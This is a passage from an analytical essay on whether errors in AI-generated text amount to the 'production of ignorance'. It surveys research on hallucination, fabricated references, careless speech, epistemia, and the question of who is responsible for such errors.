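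Labels can also mislead, because readers may take a statement about where a text came from as a judgement of its accuracy. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, tested this on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate both true and false headlines as less accurate, so it did not help them tell the two apart. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

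## Is it right to call this the production of ignorance?

The founders of agnotology meant "the production of ignorance" to include ignorance that institutions produce without planning to, and in that sense the phrase can apply to generated text. If it covers only deliberate deception, most errors in generated text need another name, and scholars have proposed several. On either definition, a false sentence produces ignorance only if it leaves someone not knowing something they could otherwise have known. Researchers have documented this far less often than they have documented the errors.

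### Does someone have to want the ignorance?

Many writers on agnotology assume that ignorance is produced intentionally. In Data & Society's *Agnotology and Epistemological Fragmentation*, danah boyd described the danger as "purposefully and intentionally seeding doubt to fragment society".

There are good reasons for this narrow use. Intent gives investigators something to look for, such as payments and internal memos, and it suggests a remedy, which is to expose or sue the people responsible. Without the requirement of intent, the term could also cover almost anything and so explain very little, since every textbook leaves things out and every research project uses money that could have paid for another.

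Kourany and Carrier consider the passive production of ignorance "at least as interesting and important" as the deliberate kind. A reader who believes a false claim is equally mistaken whatever the writer's motive. Deliberate campaigns also depend on people who don't share their aims, such as the journalists who ended stories about smoking with the industry's denial. The publisher's description of Proctor and Schiebinger's 2025 volume mentions deliberate manufacture but also says ignorance has "countless agents and authors".

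The wider definition needs a limit. A reasonable one is to say that an arrangement produces ignorance only if changing it, with everyone's motives the same, would leave people knowing more. Elsevier's template for conference papers probably produced phantom references in this way, while an isolated typing error can't be traced to any particular arrangement. Tests that reward guessing are a more important example. Developers want accurate models however they score them, but the scoring affects how often the models guess. Even here, the evidence shows only that the scoring produces more false answers, not how many people believed them.

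In *Artificial ignorance*, Ray and Nolan (2025) apply the word agnotology to AI and define it as "the deliberate production of ignorance". They describe how industries manipulate public understanding of science to protect profits and limit liability. But the causes they emphasise, private funding and technology that makes research "more opaque and less accountable", could leave people ignorant even if no company wanted that. Part of their explanation therefore supports the wider view of agnotology, even though their definition supports the narrow one. They argue that AI has made an existing, deliberate process worse, which doesn't establish that agnotology includes accidental errors.

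Philosophy World Democracy's *Science in the storm 4* (2021) similarly describes agnotology as the study of how private interests disrupt scientific knowledge, then proposes analysing AI in the same terms.

Others look for the ignorance inside the model. Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked models from 2023 for the birth dates of 128 people, wording each question in 32 slightly different ways. GPT-4 gave the right date 54.4 percent of the time. When all 32 wordings produced the same date, it was right 90.8 percent of the time, so about one in ten of these fully consistent answers was still wrong. Jacomy and Borra call such an error an "unknown unknown", because nothing in the output shows that the model lacks the answer. But a wrong date in a model makes nobody ignorant until someone relies on it, so for agnotology the model's gaps matter only as a possible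 cause of ignorance.

### Bullshit and artificial ignorance

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater want to replace "hallucination" with "bullshit". They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by people who don't care whether what they say is true. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they argue that it fits a chatbot's true statements as well as its false ones, because nothing in the process checks either. They think "hallucination" suggests a mind whose senses have briefly failed, which makes the program seem human and can shift blame away from its users and programmers.

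*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* questions whether Frankfurt's category suits a language model. A person who talks bullshit could have cared about the truth, but software can't care about anything, so "indifference" is a metaphor too. Models also have some connection to the truth, since their confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent and developers now train them partly for accuracy. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that a statistical connection with the truth is not concern for it. But then "bullshit" would apply equally to a model that never made a mistake, and the word wouldn't help users decide which answers to check.

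Flyvbjerg (2025), in *AI as artificial ignorance*, also relies on Frankfurt. He ran simple tests and concluded that AI mixes true, false and ambiguous statements in ways that make them hard to tell apart. He blames exaggerated expectations of AI on people confusing generative AI with artificial general intelligence. He advises being highly sceptical of AI for now.

General scepticism also leads people to doubt true statements, as they did with headlines labelled "AI-generated". Readers would benefit more from knowing when to be suspicious, for instance when a question is obscure or an answer depends on a single source.

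### Careless speech

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, put more of the blame on companies. They call the problem "careless speech" and worry less about obvious inventions than about small inaccuracies, oversimplifications and one-sided answers in a confident tone. They describe these errors as "an effect of design choices", because truthfulness competes with other goals, such as helpfulness, profitability and customer adoption. The people who rate answers during training also seem to prefer assertive ones.

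They predict that these errors will slowly degrade knowledge and make it more uniform. They propose a legal duty for providers of general-purpose models to minimise careless speech and represent a wider range of sources. They found few comparable duties in EU law, and those mostly applied to particular professions, sectors or state bodies. The most promising precedent they found was a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. University of Oxford (2024) adds that companies would have to be open about their training data and build fact-checking and confidence scores into their products.

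The evidence that models cite sources that don't support their claims and drop qualifications fits Wachter and colleagues' emphasis on subtle errors. Their prediction about long-term harm is harder to test, and they admit that such harm is hard to measure. A court would also need some way to decide what counts as careless. Wachter and colleagues want developers to align models with the truth through open, democratic processes. Public participation could help decide which viewpoints a model should represent, but it can't settle factual questions such as whether a drug works.

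### Epistemia and its critics

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a problem that would remain even if models stopped making mistakes. They call it "epistemia": plausible language takes the place of evaluation, and users feel that they know something without having judged it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect the danger to grow as the technology improves, because people find it easier to skip that judgment when models are more convincing.

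Some of their recommendations follow from this. They want tests of whether a model withholds an answer when it should. They want systems to disclose which checks they did not perform, such as consulting sources, instead of carrying a general "AI" label. They also want schools and employers to teach people when to postpone judgement. The disclosure would be more useful than the current labels because it would tell readers what they still have to check.

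One of the seven differences they list between human and machine judgement already looks wrong. They say a language model "must always produce an output" and so can't suspend judgement, but models can abstain, as GPT-5-mini did on most SimpleQA questions. Although an abstention is still text, the reader gets a warning instead of a false answer.

It's also doubtful that accepting a correct answer without checking it is ignorance. People learn most things from others, and someone who reads the right departure time on a reliable timetable knows when the train leaves. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a milder description, in which models reliably pass on information that people have reasoned out, but the models have no access to the reasons. A user could then learn that something is true without learning why. The reasons hardly matter for a train time,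 but a doctor needs them to decide whether a finding applies to an unusual patient.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but reject the comparison behind it. In their view, Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who has colleagues, instruments and institutions with a model that has none of these. Individuals also misjudge evidence and express too much confidence, and science is reliable largely because its procedures catch such faults. Astronomers can learn from a telescope even though it doesn't see as a person does. Cabitza and Colombo therefore want to assess the whole process, from the user's question to the checking and use of the answer.

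Cabitza and Colombo compare two clinicians using the same model. One asks it a question and reads the reply. The other uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary, and shows where sources conflict. That clinician also has to verify and countersign each statement before it enters a patient's record. Cabitza and Colombo consider the second arrangement much better because it lets people trace a claim and makes someone answerable for it. They also recommend deliberately slowing users down when an error could do serious harm. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard retrieval as a partial remedy that may even make answers more persuasive.

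Some evidence supports this view. Conferences caught nonexistent references by changing how they reviewed papers, without changing the models. But the two clinicians are hypothetical, and a countersignature can become a formality. Referees and editors were also supposed to check papers, yet many fabricated references got past them. So a hospital would have to measure whether its doctors open the guideline passages.

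### Can developers expect an error without intending it?

In February 2025, Google's AI Overviews repeated as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers, though Google did not intend to mislead anyone. Shao (2025) uses this case in *New sources of inaccuracy?* to argue that AI errors are a distinct form of misinformation. She defines misinformation as anything that contradicts the best available evidence.

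But developers know that their models will make mistakes. Wachter and colleagues collected the notices that companies gave users in 2023 and 2024. Google's help page said that Gemini "will make mistakes" and that the feature for double-checking its answers could too. Microsoft warned that Bing's answers might sound convincing but be wrong, while advertising Bing as "like having a research assistant".

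AI companies fall somewhere between the tobacco industry and a printer who makes an honest misprint. Cigarette makers would have lost sales if everyone had understood the evidence that smoking is harmful, whereas an AI company would usually benefit if its model stopped giving false answers. But although the company can't foresee each false answer, it has measured how often they occur and, unlike the printer, sells the product anyway. The errors are unintended, but it would be misleading to call their overall rate an accident.

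Selling a product with a known error rate isn't necessarily wrong. Medical tests have known error rates too, and doctors would miss many diseases if they used only perfect ones. Much depends on how many correct answers would be lost by reducing the errors. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini and only slightly fewer correct ones. A company would struggle to justify choosing o4-mini's behaviour for a medical reference tool. In Yona and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, avoiding most errors meant discarding about half of the correct answers, and a developer could reasonably refuse to do that.

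What users know also matters. A notice that answers may be wrong gives no error rate and doesn't identify the riskiest questions. Shao observes that different fields tolerate different amounts of error, and suggests studying how people negotiate what is acceptable. Companies now make much of that decision when they choose how to train and test a model. If a company hid its error measurements, or paid for research to distract from them, it would be copying the tobacco industry. The known cases of fabricated references can be explained without such conduct.

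### Who is responsible?

Authors are the obvious people to blame for a fabricated reference, because they put their names on the paper and looking up a title takes a minute. The same goes for a lawyer who cites a fabricated case. This argument is weaker when the fault is hard to see. Someone who asks for a summary wants to avoid reading the original, so they are unlikely to notice that the model has left out a qualification.

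Developers can prevent such faults for many users at once, and they know more about how their models fail. But they can't control what people do with a general-purpose tool, and Shao notes that vague or contradictory prompts make errors more likely. Strict liability might also lead companies to block useful answers along with harmful ones.

A business that offers a chatbot to its customers has less of an excuse. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misled a customer about discounts for bereaved travellers, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling makes it harder for companies to blame their software, though it doesn't settle what the model's developer owes anyone.

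Publishers can run the same program on every manuscript, and they control corrections to what they have published. They can be expected to act when someone reports that a reference doesn't exist, but not to compare every sentence with its source.

Holding one of these groups responsible doesn't excuse the others. A researcher can use a tool carelessly, and its developer may have made it needlessly unreliable. But when several people share a duty to check, each can easily leave it to someone else. Cabitza and Colombo's countersignature would at least make one named person answerable for each claim.

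### The sceptics' case

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that the web already contained more false material than people wanted to read, so producing more would have little effect. They also doubted that better-made or personalised falsehoods would persuade many more people.

The argument about demand still works well for generated websites that hardly anyone visits. It works less well for chatbots, whose errors reach people who have asked a question, want a true answer, and may have no reason to think they got a false one.

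A stronger sceptical argument is that AI should be compared with what people used before. Human authors made quotation errors long before ChatGPT, newer models rarely invent references, and people seem to learn about as much about politics from chatbots as from search engines. If a chatbot replaces a less reliable source, its users can end up better informed despite its mistakes. In that case, "production of ignorance" describes only the harmful effects of something that is beneficial overall.

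AI also produces new knowledge. In mathematics, AI systems have found new proofs, and programs called proof checkers have verified that every step follows from the ones before. If a model makes up a step, the check fails, so the error wastes little more than computing time. Most questions in history, medicine or politics have no such checker.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues still expect AI to keep improving quickly and to bring broad benefits, but they think institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. For generated text, those institutions include peer review, libraries and courts,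 which have to check claims more slowly and less reliably than an automatic proof checker verifies proofs.

AI could increase knowledge overall and still produce ignorance. The Council for Tobacco Research paid for a lot of good science while its sponsors kept smokers in doubt, and a new theorem doesn't help someone who has learned faulty Greenlandic from Wikipedia. The overall balance matters when deciding whether people should use AI for a task, but it can hide losses to particular groups. To find those losses, researchers would have to test what people learn with and without AI on obscure subjects and in small languages.
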